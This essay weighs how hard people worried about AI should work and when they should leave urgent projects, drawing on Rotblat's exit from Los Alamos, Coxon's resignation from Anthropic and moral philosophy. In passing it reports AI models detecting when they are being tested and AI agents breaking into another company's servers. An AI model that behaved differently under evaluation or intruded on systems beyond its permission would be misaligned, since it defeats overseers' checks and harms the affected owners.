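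It probably helps to do some of this thinking before the hard work starts. Somebody about to spend six months on a campaign could write down what result would persuade them to stop, and give the note to a friend who isn't involved. If that result comes in and they want to continue, they will at least have to explain to the friend why it no longer counts.

### Biased members of a sensible group

Another reader, Toby, thought that what matters is whether the group acts sensibly, even if its members don't. In a court, the prosecution and the defence each argue for an assigned conclusion, in the hope that the better argument wins. If AI safety worked like that, people could commit fully to their own projects and leave the judging to the whole field.

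Groups can sometimes correct individual errors. If five people each judge the direction correctly 55% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority will be right about 59% of the time, which nearly makes up for the fall from 0.60 to 0.55 in the model. But if all five want the same project to succeed, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and a vote will help very little.

Schmied replied that AI safety lacks the pressure that corrects a market. A business that misjudges its customers eventually loses money and closes, while a group that misjudges its effect on the long-term future can carry on indefinitely. Schmied also suspects that the most influential people tend to be those who work hardest, so their biases would spread furthest. Toby's court needs a judge as well as two sides. In AI safety, some people tell researchers to join the AI companies and others tell them to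 quit, but nobody has the authority to decide between them.

Schmied imagines a partial remedy in which people who try extremely hard admit that they can't think clearly about their work and warn colleagues to be careful about listening to them. Schmied would respect them more for this and regrets that nobody ever does it. This is understandable, because they usually also have to persuade a funder that the project is worth paying for. An organisation could get much of the benefit by having somebody outside a project decide whether it continues.

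### No neutral choice

Toby also objected that people are responsible for what they fail to prevent as well as for what they do. If so, doing less isn't a safe default. Somebody who works half as hard on a good law that then fails by one vote has contributed to a bad result, just as somebody who pushed for a bad law has.

Schmied agreed that people shouldn't respond by doing nothing. Distorted judgement lowers the expected value of acting, and people have to weigh that against everything else. In the model, working 50% harder with judgement at 0.55 yields 0.15, which is less than the 0.20 from normal effort but more than the zero from doing nothing. Only somebody whose judgement is below 0.50 should stop, and even they would do better to find out what is wrong and change direction.

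The advice creates another problem if only some people take it. People who worry that they might be doing harm are the most likely to work less, and they may also have the best judgement. If influence goes to whoever works hardest, as Schmied suspects, they will lose some influence to colleagues who never had such doubts. A careful researcher who wants to go from 60 hours a week to 45 should therefore first cut time spent carrying out plans, and keep going to the meetings where people choose which plans to pursue.

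## Leaving an urgent project: Joseph Rotblat in 1944 and Jacob Coxon in 2026

Someone who checks their direction may conclude that they should leave the project. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American atomic bomb project in 1944, when he learned that the danger that made him join didn't exist. Jacob Coxon left the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought his industry was adding to the danger. Their colleagues believed the work was extremely urgent, and nearly all of them stayed.

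### A bomb to deter Germany

Rotblat was living in Poland when he realised that splitting atoms might produce an enormous explosion. He found the thought agonizing and put it out of his mind. After he moved to the University of Liverpool in 1939, he began to fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb, and on a visit home he asked his mentor, Ludwik Wertenstein, for advice. According to Lizka, in *Remembering Joseph Rotblat born on this day in 1908*, Wertenstein found no mistake in the physics and wouldn't tell him what to do, but said he would not work on such a project himself. Two days after Rotblat got back to Liverpool, Germany invaded Poland. His wife was trapped there, and the Nazis later murdered her. That November he proposed a study of whether an atomic bomb was possible.

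Rotblat wanted a bomb only to deter Germany from using one. Miller (2005), in *Leaving the Manhatten Project*, quotes him as saying that he never envisaged using it, "not even against the Germans". Many others joined because they also feared a German bomb. IEER's *Always the Target* names Enrico Fermi, Hans Bethe and several other scientists from Europe whose overriding reason for taking part was to have the bomb before Hitler did.

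Rotblat reached Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, in early 1944. In his account, *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he describes a dinner that March at which General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. The Soviets were then allies, and thousands of them were dying every day fighting Germany. Rotblat was shocked. He had also started to doubt that Germany could match the resources he saw around him. But he kept working because, as he explained in an interview for the National Security Archive, the Germans might still find a shortcut.

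Late that year, American intelligence officers entered Strasbourg and found evidence that Germany had no large bomb project. James Chadwick, who led the British team at Los Alamos, told Rotblat, who asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Shortly before he died in 2005, Rotblat told a writer for The New York Review of Books that he had decided to leave because of the news from Strasbourg, not Groves's remark.

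Rotblat wrote in *The Early Days of Pugwash* (Physics Today, 2001) that Germany had practically given up on the bomb as early as 1942. So even he spent most of a year at Los Alamos guarding against a threat that had already passed. He couldn't have known that in the spring of 1944, but because he was there for a specific reason, one piece of news was enough to make him leave.

### Why his colleagues stayed

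Rotblat says the reason he heard most often for staying was scientific curiosity. His colleagues wanted to know whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. He thought these groups were a minority, and that most scientists had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide what happened to their work.

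This is one man's account, forty years later, of people who chose to stay. After Rotblat asked to leave, security officers forbade him to discuss the question, so he relied on earlier conversations and some much later ones.

Richard Feynman, who stayed, gave a different explanation. He too had joined because of Germany. He later told the BBC that it didn't occur to him to reconsider when Germany was defeated, and that he thought this had been immoral. CERN Courier summarises his answer as having forgotten, in the race against time, why he had joined. A friend of his recalls on Web of Stories that the scientists were so caught up in making the bomb work that they hardly noticed their original reason for building it was gone. In his 2001 article, Rotblat attributed the undiminished pace of work after Hitler's defeat largely to inertia.

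Other evidence supports what Rotblat said about curiosity. The historian Mark Fiege argues in *The Atomic Scientists, the Sense of Wonder, and the Bomb* that curiosity and wonder drew these physicists into the research that led to the bomb. Robert Wilson, another physicist at Los Alamos, wrote that he hadn't really understood what they were making until he watched the test explosion. Almost all of them then began to discuss its consequences intensely. Feynman and Wilson can't speak for everyone, but their accounts suggest that Rotblat was too harsh about the majority. At least some of them had scruples but didn't consider them in time.

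The pace of work may have mattered. Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory had solved most of their main problems and were working less intensely, according to CERN Courier, and they began to discuss what would happen after the war. In June 1945 a committee there sent the government the Franck Report, which asked it not to use the bomb against civilians and called for international control of nuclear energy. This fits Elias Schmied's argument that people who try very hard have less room to reflect. However, people at Los Alamos also discussed the use of the bomb "quite a lot", as Rotblat told the National Security Archive, and still continued their work.

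### The war with Japan

Rotblat's colleagues had a serious argument for continuing after Germany surrendered in May 1945. The war with Japan went on, and a scientist who believed the bomb would end it sooner could think that the project had a new purpose and that stopping would lead to many more deaths.

A project can still be worth finishing after the first reason for it is gone, but here the new reason was very different. Rotblat had wanted a weapon that nobody would use, to deter an enemy who might have one too. Japan couldn't build an atomic bomb, and the plan was to use one against it. Somebody who had joined to deter Germany would have needed to ask whether they would have joined for this purpose alone, which Feynman admitted he never did. Many might well have said yes.

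It is also hard to show that leaving did any good. The bomb project continued without Rotblat, and because he had to pretend he was going home out of worry for his wife, his departure couldn't persuade anyone else. The Chicago scientists stayed and protested, and the government dropped the bombs anyway. Rotblat had more effect later, when he helped organise the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. He shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize for that work. Even so, he wrote in 1985 that he couldn't guarantee he would behave differently if a similar situation arose.

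### Coxon's resignation

Coxon is a 27-year-old British researcher who studied mathematics and spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training an AI model, in which the model learns to predict text. He did most of this work at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced his resignation in seven posts on X. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprints them in full.

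Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, and that both were racing to build a superintelligence that could improve itself. He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't taken in how much was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but that they believed they had to build superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly. He called this "a hubristic gamble" that no private company should take on its own. He was optimistic that the American companies could agree to slow down, but said that preventing a global race might require a sacrifice as large as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

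He asked other researchers to think about what the next few years would feel like, and whether to keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions. He didn't ask them to resign.

The next day he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its competitors. He worried about what it would do later, since people under pressure to race have to cut corners. He also found it increasingly hard to trust safety tests, because the models could detect when they were being tested.

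The most important difference between the two men is that Rotblat's original reason for the work had lapsed. He could stop without deciding whether the bomb was good or bad, because the German bomb it was meant to deter didn't exist. Coxon had received no such news, and Anthropic still had competitors to race. He left because he had come to judge that the race itself, including Anthropic's part in it, added to the danger. He may be right, but no discovery like the one in Strasbourg can settle the question.

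Anthropic's reasoning, as Coxon describes it, is close to Rotblat's in 1939. In both cases, people build something dangerous because they fear somebody worse will have it first. Coxon objects partly because the companies treat the race as something they can't change, when they could try to end it by agreement.

### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

Few people at the companies disputed the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, but he stayed in his job. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, also quotes Hubinger's view that Anthropic "is trying its best" but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to find one.

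paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, collects other responses. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the time called for "extreme caution". OpenAI declined to comment to three news outlets, while Anthropic's official statement mentioned "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". On 13 September its head, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But the day before, Amodei had published an essay about pacing AI development which said that this didn't mean halting training or technical progress. By then Coxon's first post had 169 million views.

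Critics pointed out that Coxon had been at Anthropic only a short time (four months by his account, six weeks according to some of them) and had worked on making models more capable, not on safety. Both points are fair, but people who had worked on safety there for longer were saying much the same thing. One of them, Joe Benton, had left Anthropic's safety team shortly before and was about to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton argues that politicians won't slow AI down while nobody outside the companies can see how fast it is improving. Benton wanted to show that independent checks are possible.

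A month later Yoshua Bengio, whose research on deep learning helped make today's AI possible, went further than Coxon. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) addressed researchers who had trained with him or learned from his work. In it, he admitted that he had long played down his colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the possibility that his life's work might do harm. He changed his mind when ChatGPT came out. He now thinks that safety work at the companies isn't slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

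Bengio has something to gain if people follow his advice. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he says it lacks time and "people like you". But he also concedes the other side's best point, that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than anyone outside.

### The case for staying

According to Benton, many safety researchers at the companies think that if they and their employers stop, less conscientious people will take over, and that if they carry on, they may be taking part in enormous harm. Hubinger's reply suggests why someone might still carry on. If nobody has a plan for aligning superintelligence, somebody has to find one, and that is easier with access to the most advanced models and to the people who decide how to train them.

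Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic knowing all this. He had spent nearly seven years at the funder Open Philanthropy, where he wrote long reports on how AI might seek power or deceive the people training it. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he announced that he would help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. That job would be hard to do from outside the company.

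The argument about replacements is weaker for some jobs than for others. Suppose a pretraining researcher brings the next model forward by ten days a year, and their replacement would bring it forward by nine. If the researcher leaves, the model arrives one day later. Now suppose a safety researcher would find ten serious flaws in a year, and their replacement would find six. If the safety researcher leaves, four flaws go unnoticed. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast should welcome even a one-day delay, so these differences give them a reason to stay in the safety job but not in the pretraining job. Coxon and Hubinger could therefore both have made the right choice.

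If Bengio is right, though, finding those four flaws may mainly help the company release the model sooner. The numbers are also based on one person leaving and the company finding somebody nearly as good, which it probably couldn't do if half of a team left at once. Bengio's appeal makes more sense as a request to many people than as advice to one. In 1944, too, one physicist's departure made little difference, but the bomb would surely have taken longer if everyone who had joined because of Germany had left with him.

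The choice also depends on how hard someone thinks the problems are, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic looks very good to people who think the problems are hard but solvable with its methods. People who think they are much harder than that expect things to go badly whichever company is ahead. The first group has a good reason to work there and the second has much less, even if both expect superintelligence in 2028.

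Coxon left the industry, Benton chose to check it from outside, Bengio started a nonprofit, and Hubinger and Carlsmith work at Anthropic. All of them think the danger is serious, and most think it is close. Urgency gave each of them a reason to do something about AI, but where to do it depended on other questions, such as what their own job contributes and how hard alignment is, which working longer hours wouldn't have answered.

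### What makes it hard to reconsider

A sunk cost is something a person has already spent and can't get back. People often carry on with a project because they have put so much into it, although only the remaining costs and benefits should count. Rotblat thought the bomb project kept going partly because the scientists had come so far that they were eager to see the end. Past work can be a legitimate reason to continue, because it leaves less to do, but if finishing would do harm, past work also brings that harm closer.

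Pay works differently. Employees at AI companies usually receive shares that become theirs to keep, or "vest", only after a certain time. Shares that haven't vested are a real cost of leaving. Coxon told Mills that Anthropic's shares vest after six months, so he gave his up by going two months early. Somebody who would have received $200,000 of shares in eight weeks might easily decide to think about resigning after that, when the next batch would be on its way. The money tells them nothing about whether the work helps or harms. (Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, which may have made his decision easier.)

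Secrecy stops people from finding out that others share their doubts. Rotblat could not tell anyone at Los Alamos why he was leaving. Coxon says that AI executives sound sensible in the press but express fear in private, and several of his colleagues spoke publicly only after he had. If several people on a team have doubts but each thinks they are the only one, none of them has much reason to speak first.

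Colleagues can also make a doubtful project feel normal. Lizka lists features of Los Alamos that probably discouraged people from acting on their concerns, including admired leaders, a shared mission against a clear enemy, and the habit of calling the bomb a "gadget". People at AI companies will recognize some of these. Coxon said that what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped people at Anthropic justify pushing ahead. He also told *Time* that many colleagues had accepted the race and thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible.

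Several things probably helped Rotblat leave. He had thought about the bomb on his own before anybody recruited him, and he had heard a man he respected refuse to work on one. At Los Alamos he lived with the Chadwicks for a time, spoke imperfect English and belonged to a small British group, so he was less absorbed in the place than most. Rotblat also recalls that Niels Bohr, one of the world's most respected physicists, used to come to his room in the mornings to hear the BBC news and sometimes stayed to talk about a future arms race.

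We know less about what helped Coxon leave. It may have helped that he had worked at two companies and could compare them, and that he hadn't been at the second long enough to build much of his life around it. But plenty of people with the same advantages have stayed.

### Conditions for stopping, set in advance

After reading about Rotblat, Lizka drew up a template for any project that raises ethical doubts or takes at least three months of full-time work. The person first writes down their main beliefs about the problem and one to three goals, specific enough that people they like might disagree. They then list red lines ("I'd definitely leave if...") and red flags, which should make them seriously consider leaving. Lizka's own notes included learning something that damaged trust in the people in charge, and finding that important sources of criticism were being closed off. Lizka suggests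 writing all this before the project starts, if possible, and sharing it with someone trustworthy.

Rotblat might have written his reason for joining and his condition for leaving in two sentences. He was there so that Germany couldn't use an atomic bomb without fear of retaliation, and he would leave if Germany turned out not to be building one. If Feynman had written the same two sentences in 1943 and a friend had sent them back to him in May 1945, he would at least have had to think about whether the war with Japan justified continuing, though he might still have stayed.

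A list of red lines wouldn't have been enough for Coxon. If he had written that he would leave when he saw Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its rivals, then by his own account that condition hadn't been met when he resigned. His worry grew as the models improved and the race continued, without any single event that crossed a line. Somebody in that position also needs to schedule a regular review, perhaps every three months, to ask whether they would take their job today if they didn't already have it.

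It also helps to decide beforehand how to treat new reasons. If the first reason for a project disappears and somebody offers another, a person could consider it as they would a job offer from a stranger, and take a week away from the project to do so. The friend who keeps the list would ideally work in another field. One reader of Lizka's post regretted having drifted into AI work without seeking out people sceptical about the risk.

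None of this is much use to someone who isn't able to leave. A researcher who has put all their savings into the cause, and sees only people who work on it, may have to stay in a job they have come to think is harmful. Six months' living costs saved and a few friends outside the company would let them leave the week a red line is crossed.

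## Gordon Worley's withdrawal and the limits of what morality demands

In the summer of 2001, when he was 19, Gordon Worley decided to save the world from AI after discussing the problem online with Eliezer Yudkowsky. On 15 November 2026 he announced that he was giving up. He writes in *Giving Up on Saving the World* (Worley, 2026) that superintelligence looks near and that the world still needs saving from it. He therefore has the same reason for urgency as Nate Soares but has made the opposite choice.

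Worley had built his life around this aim, but he mostly pursued it in his spare time. He started a doctorate in mathematics, left it, joined a startup and got married. After the company and the marriage failed, he moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2013, took a job at another startup, and worked on AI safety on nights and weekends. By 2020 he was more interested in philosophy than in engineering, so he began a book to help other people think clearly about AI. He finished it this year. If he averaged ten hours a week (a guess, since he doesn't say), 25 years would come to 13,000 hours, or about six and a half years of full-time work. That is a lot of work but hardly an all-out effort, which may be partly why he lasted so long.

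### Why he stopped

One of Worley's reasons is personal fit. He thinks the most useful work is now in policy and politics, which he has long avoided. That reason wouldn't apply to an experienced lobbyist, and it might not have applied to Worley in 2015, when more of the work was research.

Another reason is that he has less time and energy. He had his fourth concussion in July and hasn't fully recovered, and he has taken on a larger role at work. Both could change by next summer, but his dislike of politics probably won't.

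He also thinks one person almost never averts a catastrophe. Many people working together saved the ozone layer, stopped acid rain and fixed the Y2K computer bug. He allows for exceptions such as Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was false.

This is a good reason to stop trying to be the hero, but a weak reason to do less. If 100,000 people together lower the risk of a catastrophe by 10 percentage points, each lowers it by one in a million on average, which is still worth 8,000 lives by the earlier arithmetic.

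Worley seems to accept this, because he hasn't stopped helping. He writes to his political representatives, calls them, and argues about AI on Twitter.

Vladimir Nesov replied that if nothing he can do matters, it doesn't matter if he gives up either, so he might as well keep taking steps in the right direction without expecting them to work. For him the main choice is between doing something full time and doing it persistently in the background. His argument works well for small steps, such as a phone call to a senator, but not for demanding ones, because people can ruin their health through efforts that make no difference to the world. Worley calls his own approach giving up, but he ends up recommending much the same thing as Nesov.

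### Singer's pond

Worley explains why he stopped, but not whether morality allowed him to. The philosopher Peter Singer made the best-known argument that people owe strangers far more than they give. *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (Singer, 1972) discusses nine million refugees from East Bengal, many of whom lacked enough food or shelter. Singer's argument rests on the principle that people ought to prevent something bad if they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. For example, somebody who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning should wade in, even though it will muddy their clothes.

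The principle makes no exception for distance or for the number of other people who could help. A child ten thousand miles away counts as much as the one in the pond, and a passer-by isn't excused because others are standing around the pond doing nothing. Singer considers someone who gives only £5 because £5 from everybody would be enough. That would be fair if everybody gave, but they don't, so a larger gift would prevent more suffering. If other people do give, less remains to be done and the duty shrinks. Worley's point about many people therefore excuses him only to the extent that those people are actually doing the work.

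Singer accepts that his argument is very demanding. By his reasoning, people should give until giving more would cause them and their dependents as much suffering as it would relieve, and many ought to work full time to relieve great suffering. He grants that people shouldn't overwork, but only because those who wear themselves out get less done. He would have to say that people should give up sleep and friends if doing so did more good than harm overall.

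In a postscript, he considers the common view that each of us is mainly responsible for our own life. He says this may be a sensible rule in normal times, but the extreme evil of people starving overrides it. Someone who expects AI to kill billions could make the same argument about AI.

However, Singer thought that nobody disputed the facts about famine or that something could be done about it, whereas people dispute both the facts about AI and whether anything can be done about it. He also says that nobody has to give aid that is unlikely to work, so his principle doesn't require anyone to join a project that may do as much harm as good. But it still requires people who can't find anything useful to do about AI to help in another way, such as by buying malaria nets.

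### Wolf, Williams and Scheffler

Some philosophers accept that an all-out effort would do more good but deny that people have to make it. In *Moral Saints*, Wolf (1982) says she is glad that neither she nor the people she cares about most are moral saints, people whose every action is as morally good as possible. Someone who spends all their time feeding the hungry isn't reading Victorian novels, playing the oboe or improving their backhand. A good life doesn't require any one of these, but a life without any such interests seems to her "strangely barren".

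Wolf accepts that feeding the hungry does more good than playing the oboe. She says it would be absurd to deny that Mother Teresa is morally better than most people, and she thinks the happiness that comes from a well-rounded life is tiny compared with the good a devoted person could do. But she argues that moral goodness is only one of the standards by which we can judge a life. People can have good reasons for their other interests and don't need a moral justification to pursue them.

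In *Saints*, Adams (1984) objects that real saints have rarely been dull and that some joys are open only to them. Wolf herself distinguishes the wish to be as good as possible from a passion for something concrete, such as becoming an Olympic swimmer. Unlike the swimmer, who decides that swimming is worth the sacrifices, the saint has to be ready to drop any other interest whenever morality demands it. An engineer absorbed in making AI safe may be more like the swimmer, in which case much of Wolf's criticism doesn't apply.

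In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart, Bernard Williams criticises the view that people should always do whatever produces the most happiness overall. This view requires people to abandon the projects they have built their lives around whenever doing so would produce more happiness, which Williams calls an attack on their integrity.

In one of Williams's examples, George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, could take a job developing them, and if he refuses, someone keener will take it. In another, Jim could shoot one of twenty captives, and if he refuses, a soldier will shoot all twenty. Williams thinks it would be wrong to tell George to take the job, but he thinks Jim probably should shoot. People considering a job at an AI company because someone less careful would otherwise take it are in a position much like George's.

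The argument from integrity doesn't favour leisure over causes, since Williams says a person's deepest commitment can be to a cause, as Worley's was for most of his adult life. The argument would have supported him in refusing to drop AI work in 2010 as much as it supports a musician in refusing to take it up.

Scheffler (1982), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, tries to turn this kind of unease into a rule. He would let people count their own interests for more than other people's, say M times as much. Let C be what a sacrifice would cost the person and B how much better the overall result would be if they made it. They may decline as long as

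B ≤ M × C.

They may still make the sacrifice if they want to. Scheffler leaves the size of M open.

The familiar advice to rest in order to do more good later applies only when rest serves that purpose, whereas Scheffler's permission covers rest that makes the world slightly worse. But he rejects treating a fixed share of one's time, such as half, as exempt from morality, because that would make everyone a perfect egoist for half the week and a perfect altruist for the other half. Someone who keeps Sundays free must still rescue a drowning child on a Sunday.

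Kagan (1982), in *Does consequentialism demand too much?*, complains that almost everyone uncritically accepts the objection about excessive demands, and he finds Scheffler's defence of the permission inadequate. He is right that disliking a demand doesn't show it to be false. Still, the feeling that there must be some limit is about as strong as the feeling that one must help the child, which Singer's argument relies on heavily.

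### Two years instead of a lifetime

Someone with short timelines could think morality requires everyone to be a saint until 2028, even if it doesn't require that for fifty years. Most people accept that morality demands more in emergencies. Philosophy Talk's *Saints, Heroes, and Well-Lived Lives* generally sides with Wolf, but holds that anyone who let a person die to finish the best meal of their life would care too little about morality. Scheffler thinks that on almost every moral view, personal projects can give way if things get bad enough, so the disagreement is about how bad they have to be.

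Wolf's limit seems weakest when the effort lasts only two years. A person can put the oboe away and take it up again in 2029 without having led a barren life. But if the catastrophe comes anyway, those two years will have been the rest of the person's life, spent without music. So the sacrifice is smallest if the effort succeeds or the danger was never that close, and largest if the effort fails.

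The limit Williams describes holds up a little better. He mentions in passing that a commitment may be what only "this section of his life" is about, so two years can be long enough for a demand to damage somebody's integrity. But he also thinks Jim should probably give way, and he wonders how much it matters that the captives are actual people in front of Jim rather than future or distant people. AI falls in between, because most of the people at risk are alive today, but nobody can identify the ones they would save by working this weekend.

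Scheffler's rule allows some arithmetic. Suppose two all-out years would cost someone a twentieth of everything they have left to live for, so C is 0.05 of a life, and suppose they may count their own interests a thousand times over. Then

M × C = 1,000 × 0.05 = 50,

and they may decline unless the extra effort would save more than 50 lives in expectation. With 8 billion people at risk, that means lowering the risk by one in 160 million. For the imaginary person who could save 8,000 lives in four years of 45-hour weeks, 70-hour weeks would add about 800 over two years if fatigue works as it did in the munition factories, so even this very generous permission wouldn't cover them. But if the extra hours lowered the risk by one in ten billion, they would save 0.8 lives, and the person could go home with a clear conscience.

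Hardly anyone can tell which of these people they are. The moral question therefore depends mostly on marginal contribution, as the practical one did. For now the pharmacist has little reason to feel guilty about a free evening, while the engineer who has to finish a safety test before a release has much more. Scheffler also leaves open whether some sacrifices are so great that morality can't require them, whatever is at stake. If there are any, giving up the chance to have children seems more likely to be one than giving up weekends.

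The appeal to "only two years" can also be repeated until the two years become ten. An online *Study Guide* to Singer's paper lists repeatability among the main objections to the pond example, and it matters here too. A couple who put off having a child two years at a time, and weigh each delay on its own, will never consider what they lose in total. Worley could have been told "only two more years" twelve times since 2001.

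### Valentine's date for reconsidering

Valentine, who cofounded the Center for Applied Rationality with Anna Salamon and others, left in 2018. Two years later he concluded that he had been using fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug". In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, posted in mid-2025, he proposed a date for checking whether others were doing the same. He suggested that if the situation in January 2028 still felt basically as it did in 2025, people worried about AI should pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom.

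He compares this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share if it falls below a set price. Investors place these orders in advance because they may not think clearly while they are losing money.

Valentine's parents had lived through many warnings of disaster. When they were young, people told them that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s and that a population collapse would destroy civilisation before 2000. Later warnings concerned Y2K and the supposed end of the Mayan calendar in 2012. His father thought people were projecting their fear of death onto the world. Valentine suspects that some people carry distress from very early in life, which makes any danger look desperate to them. He isn't sure of this, and he grants that AI is a real concern.

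His more practical argument is that alarm can harm people without making them safer. It makes sense to frighten everyone in a house that is on fire, but if the house is sinking into quicksand over several decades, frightening them exhausts them and leaves them in the same danger. He thinks the AI risk community has been frightening people for about twenty years, with unclear results. He has also seen fear make people deceitful and contemptuous of outsiders, and admits that he behaved badly himself.

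Commenters raised several objections, and the most damaging was that he had chosen the wrong year. One said that most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032–2037 most likely, so a quiet 2028 was what they already expected. Suppose somebody gives even odds to two explanations of the alarm. Either the danger is real and has a 20% chance of arriving before 2028, or the alarm is mostly habit and nothing will arrive by then. After a quiet start to 2028, the probability that it was habit rises only from 50% to

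1 ÷ (1 + 0.8) ≈ 56%.

Forecasts have changed since then. If someone now thinks the real danger has a 50% chance of arriving before 2028, a forecast near the middle of the AI Futures range for AI that beats top experts, the same calculation gives 67%. Valentine's test is therefore fairer to people with the shortest forecasts today than it was to most people in 2025, although even they shouldn't treat it as decisive.

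Another commenter pointed out that a delay is little evidence of how dangerous superintelligence will be once it exists, and compared waiting to find out with pulling a trigger to see if the gun is loaded. A third commenter thought Valentine had the order backwards, since people should relax now and work hardest near the end. Valentine admitted that he had expected people's predictions to be testable sooner than they were. He would have liked people to relax at once but didn't think he could persuade them, so he had tried to get them to agree on a later date.

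It already looks unlikely that January 2028 will feel like mid-2025, now that AI agents have broken into another company's servers and are measurably speeding up AI research. But Valentine said in the comments that he expected the situation to look worse and worse. He wanted a way to tell a worsening situation from a worsening mood. He suggested that one sign of a worsening mood would be forecasts of AI's arrival repeatedly turning out too early. Over the eighteen months that Todd reviewed, nearly everybody's forecasts were too late, which is good evidence against Valentine's explanation, at least for that period.

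It is also harder than it seems to judge whether past alarms were justified. New Year's Day 2000 passed quietly. Valentine's parents saw Y2K as a panic over nothing, whereas Worley lists it among the disasters that people worked together to prevent. If 2028 is quiet because the AI companies agreed to slow down, people will have the same argument about AI. And any list of past warnings about human extinction can include only those that didn't come true, because nobody would survive to record one that did.

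Still, somebody who felt as frightened in 2006 and 2016 as they do now can't treat that fear as evidence that 2026 is more dangerous, and they shouldn't cancel a holiday because of it. But they can still look at METR's measurements or read about the break-ins, which would be just as worrying if nobody had raised an alarm before.

### An ordinary life under short timelines

Some people look at this evidence, expect transformative AI within a few years, and choose an ordinary pace anyway. In *A defence of slowness at the end of the world*, Sarah describes living in both a Fast World, where everything may change within a few years, and a Slow World, where there is always next year. She thinks people trying to reduce the risk from AI should work in the Fast World but not live in it.

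Her main reason is other people. When a friend gets engaged, she wants to look forward to decades of marriage with them, without silently counting down. When somebody she loves dies, she wants to feel the loss of all the years they won't have together. She also doesn't want to pity teenagers on their way to school for making plans, partly because she could be wrong and partly because she dislikes the attitude. And she prefers a slow life, with three cups of coffee in bed on a Sunday and the same pub every other weekend.

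Only one of her reasons is about making better decisions. People who think they have very little time may treat every opportunity as one of the last, and so spend money they later wish they had kept or miss chances that take years to produce results. Her other reasons are about the worth of the life itself, so she would presumably still want her Sunday coffee even if skipping it made her 5% more productive.

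Sarah admits that her approach involves a form of denial. She wants to delude herself "as thoroughly" as she can much of the time. This could work for a friend's wedding, but it is riskier for anyone deciding whether to start a seven-year training course, because they need to use the same forecast at home as at work.

*Dying with Whimsy* reaches a similar place without the denial. Its author expects radical change in one to four years, though it could take around ten years longer, and puts the odds of things going badly at about even. People should do whatever useful work they can find, and there is enough time left that they should avoid burning out. That part of the advice is about effectiveness. The rest isn't. The author used to believe strongly in delayed gratification, and now tells readers to take the trip they have been putting off, sing karaoke, and wear the cat ears they always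 wanted to wear, because these may be the last years they have. (The advice excludes anything physically dangerous, in case things turn out fine.)

One commenter liked the spirit of this but worried that talking as if doom were nearly certain would discourage people from trying to prevent it. Another replied that you can both live whimsically and work to save the world, in whatever balance you choose.

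Singer would probably answer that cat ears and coffee don't have moral importance comparable to that of a person's life. Neither writer tries to rebut that, so they need something like Wolf's view or Scheffler's permission to justify stopping at six o'clock if extra work would clearly save people, but not if it would achieve nothing.

The two also disagree about money. Sarah wants to keep open the bets that succeed only if there is plenty of time, while *Dying with Whimsy* tells people to spend on whatever would improve their lives now. Sarah's advice is better only if the world lasts, but most people can partly follow both. Somebody with $10,000 can spend $2,000 on a trip and leave the rest in the bank.
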